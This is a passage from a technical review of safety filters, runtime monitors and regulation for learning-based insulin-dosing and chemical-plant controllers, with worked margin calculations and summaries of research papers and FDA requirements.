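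The MPC's model is deliberately wrong. The simulated patient obeys the Bergman equations, but with different values of $p_2$, $p_3$ and $n$. Together these make insulin about a third stronger in the long run than the MPC assumes, and its action takes 139 minutes to halve instead of 49. There were no failures in the first 100 training runs, compared with an average of 10 for an ordinary RL controller trained beforehand on the same wrong model. However, the reward function penalises a failure only when glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, and a patient could be in a coma long before that, so the absence of failures does not show that the simulated patient stayed safe.

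The method also had no failures on a stirred-tank reactor, where ordinary RL averaged 7 failures even after training on the model. In the real reactor, one reaction is 10% faster than the model assumes and the activation energy of another is 5% higher. Because reaction rates depend exponentially on activation energy, the 5% change slows the second reaction by about two thirds at 130 °C. That reaction releases the most heat per mole, so the real reactor runs cooler than the model predicts under the same conditions. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when the model underestimates the heat released.

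The MPC alone had no failures in either test, so the blend improved performance but not safety. When Tian and colleagues reduced the patient's $p_2$ or $n$ to three eighths of the model's value or less, the MPC failed at first. In some cases the learned controller adapted quickly enough to prevent further failures, but only after the patient had been harmed.

Blending the MPC's dose with the learned controller's isn't a safety filter, because nothing checks the combined dose. If the MPC's dose is zero and the learned controller's is 3 units, a weight of 0.9 on the MPC still delivers 0.3 units. Tian and colleagues also prove that the best weight for the MPC is zero once the learned controller has found the optimal rule. The method is therefore meant to remove the MPC's protection when that raises expected reward, without requiring evidence of safety.

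### Letting RL tune only the recipe

Brandner and Lucia restrict what the learned controller can decide. Operators run many batch processes by a recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as "increase the feed until the mass reaches a set value". Simple feedback controllers handle the temperature. In the polymerisation study, RL sets only the 14 numbers in the recipe, including the speed of the feed increase, the temperature targets and the strength of the feedback. It sets each number when the recipe needs it, based on the reactor's state.

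In 50 simulated batches, none of the three recipe-based controllers broke a limit, and on average they finished more than an hour faster than a manually tuned recipe. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 controllers that set the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 of these finished all 50 batches within the time allowed, and the best one broke a limit in 1.54% of the recorded states.

When the model is wrong, the recipe has an advantage over a forecast-based filter because its temperature feedback responds to the measured temperature and can correct some errors that a forecast would miss. But the study doesn't show how large those errors can be, because training and testing used the same reactor model. With no violations in fifty batches, the true violation rate could still be up to 6% at 95% confidence. Brandner and Lucia expect recipes to be safe within an expert-approved range of settings,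 but they don't prove this for every combination.

### When an optimistic forecast passes an overdose

In the first example, the filter allowed 0.4 units because it assumed that each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. Suppose the patient is more sensitive and each unit actually lowers it by 70. With the 0.6 units already active, the total of 1 unit takes glucose from 120 to 50. Giving no more insulin would have left it at 78, so the filter allowed an overdose when a safe choice was available. A threshold of 80, as in Kwon and colleagues' shield, would have limited the dose to 0.2 units, but glucose would still have fallen to 64.

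The margin needed depends on the starting glucose. Let $G$ be current glucose, $m$ the margin above 70, and $k$ the true effect of insulin divided by the effect the model assumes. The filter allows enough active insulin for a predicted fall of $G-70-m$, but the real fall is $k$ times as large. Glucose stays at or above 70 only if

$$m\ge\left(1-\frac1k\right)(G-70).$$

| Insulin stronger than the model assumes by | Margin at 120 mg/dL | Margin at 180 mg/dL | Margin at 250 mg/dL |
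|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 18 | 30 |
| 40% | 14 | 31 | 51 |
| 100% | 25 | 55 | 90 |

A fixed margin of 10 covers a 40% error only up to a starting glucose of 105. At higher levels the filter allows more insulin, so the same percentage error has a larger effect. This makes TSODE's bypass at high and rising glucose especially risky, although incoming food often makes a large dose appropriate then.

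The table assumes that the learned controller uses all the insulin the filter allows. A good controller targets a glucose level well above 70, so the filter's errors matter mainly when the controller is also wrong. But both may be wrong at the same time if they learned from the same data. In Huang and colleagues' design, a single network both finds the dose with the highest reward and checks whether it is safe. If the network underestimates a patient's sensitivity to insulin, it can recommend too much and then approve it. A separate limit on total active insulin would be less likely to fail at the same time.

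Frequent checks with small doses also help, because the filter can reduce later doses if glucose falls faster than expected. Some filters also adjust their margins based on observed errors. But insulin acts slowly and the sensor lags, so several doses can go in before the error becomes visible.

### What caution costs

The TSODE results give a rough idea of how caution affects patients. Compared with PID, TSODE reduced the time glucose spent below 70 by about three hours a day and increased the time above 180 by about an hour and a half, which is a good trade because low glucose is the more immediate danger. The fixed meal-dose formula caused no low glucose but left patients above 180 for more than 20 hours a day. These controllers differ in more than the filter, so the filter alone doesn't explain the differences in results.

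A wide margin does little harm when glucose is high and the forecast is right, because treatment doesn't aim to bring glucose down to 70 mg/dL. It does more harm when the filter has no record of a meal, because the filter then predicts a fall that won't happen and blocks insulin the patient needs. Stopping insulin is also safe only for a limited time, since a person with type 1 diabetes who gets too little insulin for many hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A fallback that stops delivery therefore needs a reliable way to restart it.

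In a reactor, the main downside of caution is lost production. Allowing for fouled cooling in the small reactor model cut the permitted feed by 9%, from 14.7 to 13.3. If the cooling is clean, that reduction is unnecessary. Stopping a batch completely can waste much more, because a half-finished polymer may be unusable.

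## How can a monitor tell that the model no longer fits?

A model that fits when engineers install a controller can stop fitting while the controller runs. A filter that relies on the model will still approve actions as before. A runtime monitor is software that checks the running system and warns when something is wrong. A limit monitor warns that the system is heading for a limit, for example that glucose will soon fall below 70 mg/dL. An assumption monitor compares forecasts with what happened and warns when the errors exceed what the margin allows for.

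Suppose a controller keeps a margin of 15 mg/dL. After lunch it forecasts a minimum of 150, but glucose falls to 125. In the evening it forecasts 130, but glucose falls to 108. A limit monitor would not warn, because glucose stayed far above the lower limit of 70. But both forecasts were more than 15 too high, so the margin would have failed if glucose had been close to the limit. That night the controller accepts a dose with a predicted minimum of 88, and glucose falls to 66. A limit monitor may detect this as glucose falls, but the insulin is already under the skin by then, so only an assumption monitor could have warned before the dose.

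One large error is weak evidence that the model no longer fits, so the monitor has to count how often the error exceeds the margin. Suppose it warns when this happens at least four times in 20 independent forecasts. If the margin still covers 95% of errors, the chance of a false alarm is 1.6%. If the patient has changed and the margin now fails 30% of the time, the monitor has an 89% chance of detecting the change within 20 forecasts, or two and a half days at one forecast every three hours.

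### Rules that a computer can check

Engineers often write the conditions for a monitor in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. The requirement that glucose $G$ stay at or above 70 mg/dL for a whole day is

$$\square_{[0,\,24\text{ h}]}\,(G\ge 70),$$

where the square means "always". A monitor can also compute a score, called robustness, that measures how comfortably the readings satisfy the rule. For this rule it is the smallest value of $G-70$ during the day. If the lowest reading is 73, the robustness is 3, and if it is 66, the robustness is −4.

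The minimum is the same for a day with one dip to 66 and a day with ten. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore add an operator that counts how long a condition holds. With 288 readings a day, the clinical target of less than 4% of time below 70 becomes

$$\mathbf{C}^{277}_{[0,\,287]}\,(G\ge 70),$$

which requires at least 277 readings at or above 70.

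The same language can express an assumption about how accurate the model's forecasts are. If $G$ is the present glucose reading and $\hat G$ is the earlier forecast of it, the rule $\square(\hat G-G\le 15)$ fails as soon as a forecast is more than 15 too high, whatever the glucose level.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies a temporal rule to forecasts instead of past readings. It puts a conformal error bound around each predicted value, computes the worst robustness within those bounds, and triggers an override if the result is negative. For example, if the predicted minimum is 88 and the bound is 23, the worst case is 65, so the robustness is −5 and the override starts. To allow for changed conditions, the method widens the bounds according to an assumed maximum distance between the old and new data. The monitor gives no warning if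 that assumed distance is too small.

### Monitors learned from simulated faults

Clinical knowledge can supply the form of a rule while data supply its thresholds. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, wrote twelve rules for insulin controllers. One of them is

$$\square\big((G<G_{\text{target}}\wedge\dot G<0\wedge \dot B>0\wedge B>\beta)\Rightarrow\neg\,\text{increase insulin}\big).$$

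Here $B$ is the insulin still active from earlier doses, and a dot marks a rate of change. In words, the controller must not increase the dose if glucose is below target and falling while active insulin is above $\beta$ and rising.

To find $\beta$ and the other thresholds, Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into controller software, such as frozen readings or doses forced to their maximum. They simulated 12-hour nights without meals or exercise for 20 virtual patients and fitted the thresholds to the runs that became hazardous. In Glucosym, a simulator based on ten real adults, about a third of the faults led to a hazard, on average three hours later.

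The finished monitor warned about two hours before a hazard on average. That was at least 1.6 hours earlier than a monitor that forecast glucose with a patient model, which predicted only the effect of the next pump command. The table compares it with two monitors that used machine learning without clinical rules. The first two columns of figures are for whole runs in Glucosym, and the others show what happened when each monitor could correct the doses:

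| Monitor | Hazardous runs missed | Hazard-free runs with a false alarm | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with learned thresholds | under 1% | 12% | 54% | 8 |
| Decision tree | under 1% | 56% | 40% | 227 |
| Neural network | 2% | 25% | 39% | 177 |

The decision tree gave the longest warning but prevented fewer hazards, partly because its many false alarms led to unnecessary corrections. Even the best monitor prevented only about half of the hazards. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the pump, which can only add or withhold insulin.

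These detection rates are for broken controller software, not for a patient who no longer matches the model. The thresholds also depend on the patient. Zhou and colleagues found that, for three patients, personal thresholds missed 0% to 2% of hazards, while thresholds learned from a group of other patients missed 21% to 28%. If a patient's insulin sensitivity changes, personal thresholds could become just as unsuitable, and the monitor would have no way to detect this.

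*KnowSafe* (2023) also predicts how much time remains before the hazard and plans a correction that can take effect within that time. This is useful for insulin delivery because a patient warned 20 minutes ahead needs sugar, while a patient warned two hours ahead may only need a smaller dose.

### Comparing the body's response with the calculation

GlucOS, an experimental insulin system for smartphones, includes an assumption monitor that a person has used in daily life. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) call it a biological invariant in *GlucOS*. The software uses recent insulin doses to calculate how much glucose should have changed and compares the result with sensor readings. If glucose falls faster than calculated, the patient is more sensitive to insulin than assumed in the model.

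If the gap is below 30 mg/dL per hour, the system raises its glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If the gap is 30 or more, the system stops insulin until the gap closes. If the gap stays that large for over two hours, the system alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

Over 90 days, one user's readings exceeded the threshold 9% of the time. They stayed above it for at least half an hour 49 times, but never for longer than 65 minutes, so the system never switched to manual dosing. When the researchers and the user reviewed the five long episodes from the final week, they found that exercise had caused all of them. The monitor therefore detected a real effect that the calculation leaves out. One user isn't enough to show how often the monitor would miss a dangerous change or stop insulin unnecessarily.

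The threshold is too high to protect a narrow margin. A steady gap of 25 mg/dL per hour never stops the pump, but it adds up to 50 mg/dL over two hours. Protecting a margin of 15 mg/dL over those two hours would require a threshold of 7.5 mg/dL per hour. The user's gap already exceeded 30 mg/dL per hour 9% of the time, so a threshold that low would stop insulin far more often.

Food can also hide a change in insulin sensitivity. Suppose a dose should lower glucose by 30 mg/dL in an hour, but the patient has become twice as sensitive, so the dose now lowers it by 60. If an unreported snack adds 35, glucose falls by 25, which is close enough to the expected 30 that the monitor detects nothing unusual. When the snack wears off, the extra insulin effect remains.

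In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) try to detect such meals from the relation between glucose and insulin. They estimate this relation over many short intervals, turn the results into a greyscale image, and train a separate image classifier for each patient. Their data cover only 55 snacks from five people. Each recording runs until two hours after the snack, so a detector that needs the whole recording would report the snack too late to prevent most of the glucose rise.

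Standard statistical tests for change work poorly here because glucose never stays constant. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) reports that several such tests raised unhelpful alarms on data from a person with a closed-loop pump. It recommends testing for a change larger than a stated size. For a safety margin, the natural size is the error the margin is meant to absorb.

### Handing over when uncertainty is high

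In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) list a safety requirement that a learned insulin controller should interrupt safely when trustworthy control isn't guaranteed. They don't specify how the controller would recognise that situation while running. One possible signal is the controller's own uncertainty.

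In *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (2020), the network produces 47 possible doses instead of one. The controller picks a low dose from this sample when glucose is near the lower limit and a high one when it is near the upper limit. Suppose the possible doses average 1 unit. The tenth percentile is 0.87 units if the standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.49 units if it is 0.4. Greater uncertainty therefore lowers the dose the controller picks when glucose is near the lower limit.

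When glucose is high, greater uncertainty has the opposite effect, raising the 90th percentile from 1.13 to 1.51 units. The paper describes this as harmless because glucose is then far from the lower limit, but insulin acts for hours, so a large dose based on an uncertain calculation can still cause low glucose later.

In 2022, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Insulin Delivery in Type I Diabetes* added an uncertainty measure to a trained insulin-dosing network without further training. The researchers had trained the network with evolution strategies, which make many small random changes to a network and move it towards those that score best. They illustrated how the measure could make the device safer.

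A more recent controller uses a language model that writes an explanation with each dose. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a separate detector that flags contradictions between the dose and the explanation, such as a large dose with an explanation that glucose is falling rapidly. The detector can catch inconsistent answers, but not those in which the dose and explanation agree and are both wrong.

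This kind of uncertainty mostly reflects how familiar the input is. If a patient's insulin sensitivity doubles overnight, the morning's glucose readings and recent doses may look like those of any other morning. The network's uncertainty then stays low, even though its dose has twice the intended effect. An assumption monitor can detect the change because it checks what happened after the dose.

### An allowance that changes after every forecast

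A fixed conformal bound relies on new errors resembling old ones. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the bound as results arrive. It keeps a permitted miss rate $\alpha_t$ and updates it after every forecast:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the long-run target, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the permitted rate, which widens the next allowance.

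Take a target of 0.2 and a speed of 0.05. A miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.04, and a hit raises it by 0.01. Suppose past glucose forecasts had Gaussian errors centred on zero with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL. For simplicity, the table keeps this record of past errors fixed:

| Step | Permitted miss rate | Allowance, mg/dL | Forecast too high by, mg/dL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 12.6 | 8 | Hit |
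| 2 | 0.21 | 12.1 | 20 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.17 | 14.3 | 22 | Miss |
| 4 | 0.13 | 16.9 | 15 | Hit |
| 5 | 0.14 | 16.2 | 24 | Miss |

After the fifth step, the permitted rate is 0.10 and the allowance is 19.2 mg/dL. The controller now requires a forecast minimum of at least 89.2 mg/dL, up from 82.6 mg/dL at the start.

The permitted rate stays level only if there are four hits for every miss, which is a miss rate of 20%. Over $T$ forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

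$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{\lambda T},$$

which is $17/T$ in this example. No assumption about the patient or the shape of the errors is necessary.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this rule to decide when a filter should hand over to a fallback controller. After each step, the filter compares its learned estimate of how safe the action was with an updated estimate based on the new state. If the first estimate was too optimistic, the filter widens its allowance.

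They tested it on simulated cars with a target of 0.2. In the harder of two environments, the estimated safety fell below zero in 36 of 1,000 steps, compared with 140 for a filter with a fixed threshold. The cars reached their goal about 1.2 times per run with either filter and 5.9 times without a filter. The step counts are based on the learned safety estimate, not on collisions, so they can't show how often that estimate was wrong.

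Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft, and the formula shows why. With a forecast every five minutes, or 288 a day, the daily miss rate can be at most 26%. For an hour with 12 forecasts, $17/12$ is more than 1, so the guarantee allows all of them to miss. After a long calm period, the permitted rate can climb to 1, which reduces the allowance to zero. It can then take 25 misses in a row, or just over two hours, to bring the rate down to zero. At that point the allowance becomes infinite and the fallback takes over. But a forecast with an infinite allowance always counts as a hit, so the permitted rate starts to rise again even if the model is still wrong.

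The filter for the cars can check each estimate at the next step, but a two-hour glucose forecast can't be checked for two hours. By then the insulin controller has made 24 more dosing decisions with the old allowance.

### Dropping the models that the data contradict

A controller can keep several models and discard those that turn out to be wrong, instead of widening the error bound of one model. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) use a theorem prover to derive two checks from each model's equations. The first determines whether an action is safe if the model is correct, and the second determines whether the system's latest behavior is consistent with the model. The controller may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and after each step it drops any model that is inconsistent with the result.

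Suppose glucose is 140 mg/dL and there are three candidate models, in which one unit of insulin lowers it by 40, 50 or 70 mg/dL. The largest dose that keeps glucose at or above 70 under all three is 1 unit. If glucose then falls by 48, with a measurement error of at most 5, only the model with a drop of 50 still fits. Later doses can then be larger than the most cautious model would have permitted. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that favors safe actions whose results would rule out more models.

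They prove that the system never becomes unsafe if one of the starting models is accurate. The data never contradict the accurate model, so it always stays in the set, and every action must be safe under it. They tested the method on simulated cars that follow another car and whose response to acceleration commands is scaled by an unknown factor. There were no crashes across 1,000 training runs, while an earlier method that relied on a single model had 204.

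The guarantee does not hold if none of the starting models is accurate. If one unit actually lowers the patient's glucose by 90, the "safe" dose takes it from 140 to 50. This result rules out all three models, but only after the patient has been harmed. The published algorithm would then allow any action, because no model is left to rule one out. An insulin controller would need an extra rule to treat an empty set of models as an alarm and switch to its fallback.

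An unreported meal is more misleading. If food raises glucose by 42 while the insulin lowers it by 90, the net fall is 48, close to the fall of 50 assumed by the model. The controller then keeps a model that underestimates the insulin's effect by almost half.

### How feedback hides a change in a plant

Chemical plants have many more sensors than patients do, and their engineers usually look for change by comparing current data with a statistical description of normal operation. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) explains that they build this description from periods with only ordinary variation and no customer complaints. A common method is principal component analysis, which finds a small number of combinations of signals that account for most of the normal variation. One statistic measures how unusual the current values of those combinations are, and another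 measures how much of the current data they do not account for.

*OperAItor* (2026) applies this method to a simulated process with 42 signals and alerts operators when either statistic exceeds its limit in three consecutive samples, taken 30 seconds apart. Each limit lies at about the 99th percentile of normal data. Alerting on single samples could cause up to 58 false alarms a day. Requiring three in a row would cut this to about one every six weeks if successive samples were independent, but real samples aren't, so false alarms would be more frequent.

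The 42 signals include the controller's outputs as well as process measurements. The outputs matter because feedback can hide a change. Suppose a reactor needs its coolant valve half open to stay at 400 K. If fouling makes the heat exchanger 30% less effective, the controller opens the valve to 71%, and the temperature stays at 400 K. A monitor that checks only temperature detects nothing until the exchanger has lost half its effectiveness. The valve is then fully open, and further fouling makes the reactor heat up.

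The Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, provides a similar case. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) gives an example in which a disturbance begins at sample 161 and control performance has fully recovered after sample 350, about nine and a half hours later at three minutes per sample. A monitor that tracked only control performance would detect nothing wrong after that.

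*Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) uses separate measures for where the process is operating and how it is changing. If both stay abnormal, the method reports a fault. If the second returns to normal while the operating point stays different, it reports a harmless change of conditions. This prevents false alarms when operators change a target, but fouling can produce the same pattern when the controller compensates for it. The plant settles at a new valve position, and the method could classify the change as harmless even though the controller's model now overestimates the cooling.

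Feedback also makes it hard to work out what has changed. Let $x$ be the reactor's distance from its target temperature and $u$ the extra cooling:

$$x_{k+1}=a\,x_k-b\,u_k,\qquad u_k=2x_k.$$

We can learn only the combined effect, $x_{k+1}=(a-2b)\,x_k$, from this loop's data. A reactor with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$ and one with $a=1.1$ and $b=0.3$ both give $x_{k+1}=0.5x_k$, so we can't distinguish them however much of this data we collect. If the cooling valve sticks, the reactor with $a=0.9$ returns to its target by itself, but the one with $a=1.1$ runs away.

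Engineers can separate the two effects with a step test, in which they change the cooling by a known amount and measure the response. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) notes that such tests disturb production and require operators to watch the process, so engineers keep them small. It proposes correcting the model from routine operating data instead. Routine data can contain useful variation, for instance when operators change a target, but a plant that runs steadily for months provides very little.

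Many MPC systems already estimate the difference between the model and the measurements, and this estimate could serve as a warning. Offset-free MPC continually updates it and adds it to the model's predictions, so the process reaches its target despite some mismatch. In *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2020) train a network to learn this difference at each target from steady-state data. They point out that the learned difference doesn't describe the mismatch while the process is moving between targets, and that the mismatch can change during operation. A correction that has grown from 1 K to 6 K is evidence of a change even if the temperature is exactly on target.

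*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) instead measures how far the controller's performance has moved from an acceptable range. This avoids adjusting a model whose errors do no harm. For safety, it has the same weakness as a limit monitor, because a hidden mismatch may not affect performance until a disturbance uses up the margin.

Good simulator results are a poor guide to how well these detectors work in a real plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) cites a benchmark of thirty detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and two pilot plants. Average scores on the real data were far below those researchers commonly publish for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

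### When the sensor is wrong

An assumption monitor compares a forecast with a measurement, so a large difference can mean that either is wrong. Suppose a reactor's thermometer starts to read 5 K too low. The measurements fall below the forecasts, just as they would if the cooling had become stronger. If engineers respond by refitting the model, it will overestimate the cooling, and the controller will hold the reactor 5 K hotter than intended. With a margin of 4 K, the true temperature could pass the limit while the display still shows a safe value.

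A second thermometer can show whether the cooling has become stronger or the first thermometer is faulty, provided they don't share the fault. A heat balance can also show this, because stronger cooling would remove more heat, which should appear in the flow and temperature of the coolant leaving the jacket. Most people with diabetes wear only one glucose sensor, so they would have to check it with a finger-prick blood test.

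A glucose sensor that suddenly reads 30 mg/dL too low could trigger the check in GlucOS and stop insulin unnecessarily. A sensor that drifts upwards is more dangerous because it can hide a real fall in glucose from both the controller and the monitor. Zhou and colleagues assume their monitor receives correct sensor data, and Venugopalan and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the sensor and that its errors stay within the manufacturer's bounds. A monitor that relies on the controller's own sensor therefore needs a separate check on that sensor.

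## What protects patients and plants in systems used today?

Insulin controllers on the market depend on protections such as fixed caps, automatic suspension, a fallback mode and a user who can take over. These are simpler than most of the protections in the research described so far. An RL controller that has run part of a Japanese chemical plant since 2022 likewise depends on simpler protections. The plant also has a separate shutdown system, which an insulin pump can't match.

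### What cleared insulin controllers do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls dosing software that works with separately cleared sensors and pumps an interoperable automated glycemic controller. Innolitics' *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller*, a copy of the agency's public list, shows 20 authorisations for eight companies from December 2019 to April 2026. Many are updates to earlier products. The agency cleared another controller, the Omnipod 6 algorithm, in June 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

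Several of these products dose from a glucose forecast. Control-IQ uses predictive closed-loop control, according to Innolitics (2019). The Omnipod 5 algorithm increases, decreases or pauses insulin according to current and predicted glucose. Tidepool Loop forecasts glucose up to six hours ahead, which covers most of a dose's effect. Innolitics notes that it gives a recommended correction dose only after the user confirms it. Medtronic's SmartGuard adjusts background insulin and gives correction doses automatically.

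The products also differ in how much information about the user they require. The iLet system needs only body mass to start and then doses autonomously, according to Innolitics. Body mass is a rough guide to insulin needs, so the algorithm has to adjust as it runs. In the study behind the iLet's clearance, time in range rose by 12 percentage points and time below 70 mg/dL fell by 0.8 percentage points.

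Public records show no sign of a cleared product that uses reinforcement learning to choose doses, but they don't rule one out. The FDA's list names products but not their methods, and the iLet summary describes its algorithm as proprietary. The Omnipod 5 summary doesn't mention machine learning.

### The limits around the algorithm

A glucose target well above 70 mg/dL acts as a margin. In December 2025 the FDA cleared an Omnipod 5 update that lets users choose a target of 100 mg/dL; the lowest option had been 110. Suppose glucose is 250 and insulin lowers it 20% more than the algorithm assumes. Insulin meant to bring glucose down to 110 lowers it by 168 instead of 140, to 82. Insulin meant to bring it down to 100 lowers it by 180 instead of 150, to 70. A real controller gives insulin in small doses and can correct along the way, but the lower target leaves less room for error.

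The manufacturer, Insulet, supported this change with a simulated trial. Innolitics' *FDA 510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025), a copy of the agency's letter and the company's summary, reports that simulated results with the 100 target met the criteria for being no worse than real-world results with the 110 target. If the virtual patients have low glucose less often than real ones, this comparison makes the new target look safer than it is. Simulating the 110 target as well would reveal this bias, but the summary doesn't report whether Insulet did this.

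After 20 minutes without sensor readings, Omnipod 5 gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin, according to Innolitics. Stopping insulin entirely would better protect against low glucose in the short term, but a sensor can be out of action for hours, and going that long without insulin could lead to ketoacidosis. The user can also switch on an exercise mode that reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL. This mode compensates for an effect of exercise that simple glucose models leave out, but only if the user remembers to turn it on.

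Other controllers only suspend and resume insulin at set thresholds, as the FDA's *Product Classification* describes. Innolitics (2026) describes a predictive version that Medtronic supplies alongside SmartGuard for use in manual mode. This version therefore protects people who dose themselves and does not provide a second check on SmartGuard's doses.

Omnipod 5 alerts the user when insulin delivery reaches its maximum, but the summary doesn't give that maximum or any cap on active insulin. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how large an error in insulin sensitivity these limits would protect against, though they can for a published research filter.

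### What the trials cover

Rodrigues and colleagues found only seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing published by July 2026. None reported an increase in severe low glucose, ketoacidosis or other serious adverse events. The trials were generally small and short, and the systems differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results. Two of the seven tested the neural copies of conventional controllers discussed earlier.

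In another of the trials, software recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes over five days. Patients' blood glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% when senior specialists set the doses. Doctors accepted 98.9% of the recommendations, which may be because the recommendations were good or because people tend to trust automated advice without checking it. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform without a doctor.

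Full automation would require the controller to detect meals itself. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that detect meals or compensate for unannounced ones. The median algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were correct. For someone who eats three meals a day, a system that matched both figures would miss a meal about every three days and detect a non-existent one about every five days. A full meal dose after a false detection could cause low glucose.

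Detecting a meal typically took 25 to 40 minutes, on top of the delay before insulin acts. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, and the reviewers didn't formally assess the studies' risk of bias. Most commercial systems still rely on users to announce meals, which avoids detection errors but introduces others when people forget to announce a meal or misjudge its size.

### What the FDA requires

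The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets binding requirements for these controllers. Manufacturers must provide clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic conditions. They must trace every identified hazard to a protective measure and show that the measure works in the final design. The controller must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump, and must record its commands, malfunctions and alarms. In general, it may use only glucose sensors and pumps that the agency has cleared for such use.

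The rule doesn't set a minimum margin, a maximum dose or an acceptable probability of low glucose. It repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". This leaves room for new kinds of controller, but the agency decides how strong the evidence must be for each product. The agency can also require data collection after a product goes on sale to look for rare harm, and it ordered such a study for Control-IQ.

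Control-IQ went through a special procedure in 2019 because no comparable device existed. Later controllers can use the shorter 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This comparison doesn't establish a bound on model error.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is closer to the methods in this field. It covers devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines as well as insulin systems. The guidance is advisory, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

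The guidance recommends that manufacturers determine how patients differ from one another and how each patient changes over time, including through daily rhythms and meals. They should then test the device in normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions. The result depends on the ranges chosen for this variation, as it does in a worst-case proof. The guidance suggests clinical literature as a source for these ranges, but published studies may not include the most unusual patients.

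The agency also suggests limits on the amount of drug, how fast delivery can change and the total delivered over time. The total should include drug the body has not yet responded to, which for a pump means active insulin. The device should alert the user if delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the goal. This alert is a simple assumption monitor, because it can show that the patient is responding less than the controller predicts.

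Displaying past delivery also helps, because a controller can hold a measurement steady while the patient gets worse, just as a reactor's controller can hide fouling. The growing dose may then be the only visible sign that something is wrong.

The guidance isn't meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning. A manufacturer that uses machine learning should describe the model, the training process and the data, and explain how well the data represent the intended patients. The agency recommends discussing the design and test plan with its staff beforehand.

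### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it obtain approval for specified changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which explains the procedure for AI-enabled devices, says a plan should contain:

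- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August reissue of this guidance, keeps the same three parts.

Suppose a company wants to retrain its glucose forecaster every year. The plan would specify what may change, which data the company will use and which tests the new version must pass. The test data should be independent of the training data. If a new version fails the tests, the company can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, or one that doesn't follow the protocol, will probably need a new submission.

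The guidance also covers software that updates itself during use, including updates that differ from patient to patient. The agency will consider plans for such updates and suggests clear limits on what they may change. For an insulin controller, a limit might prevent the software from raising its estimate of a patient's daily insulin needs by more than 10% a week. This limit would slow the effect of a bad update but wouldn't detect that the update was bad.

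The choice of test matters at least as much as the boundary. A protocol that checked only forecast error on existing records would have passed Lee and colleagues' neural network, because its error at 30 minutes was well below that of Loop's simpler forecaster. But time in range was lower when the network was used to set doses than when Loop's forecaster was. A protocol for an insulin controller therefore needs a test in which the new version affects the patient's glucose, at least in simulation.

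Some insulin controllers already have approved plans, including Diabeloop's DBLG2 (FDA, 2025) and the SmartGuard version cleared in February 2026 (FDA, 2026). The April 2026 version of Control-IQ+ and the Omnipod 6 algorithm have none. The database entries don't list the permitted changes. Having a plan doesn't mean a product uses AI, since the law also allows plans for other devices.

### Reinforcement learning on a working distillation column

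ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. An earlier attempt to automate the task with conventional control failed, partly because changes in the weather disturb the process.

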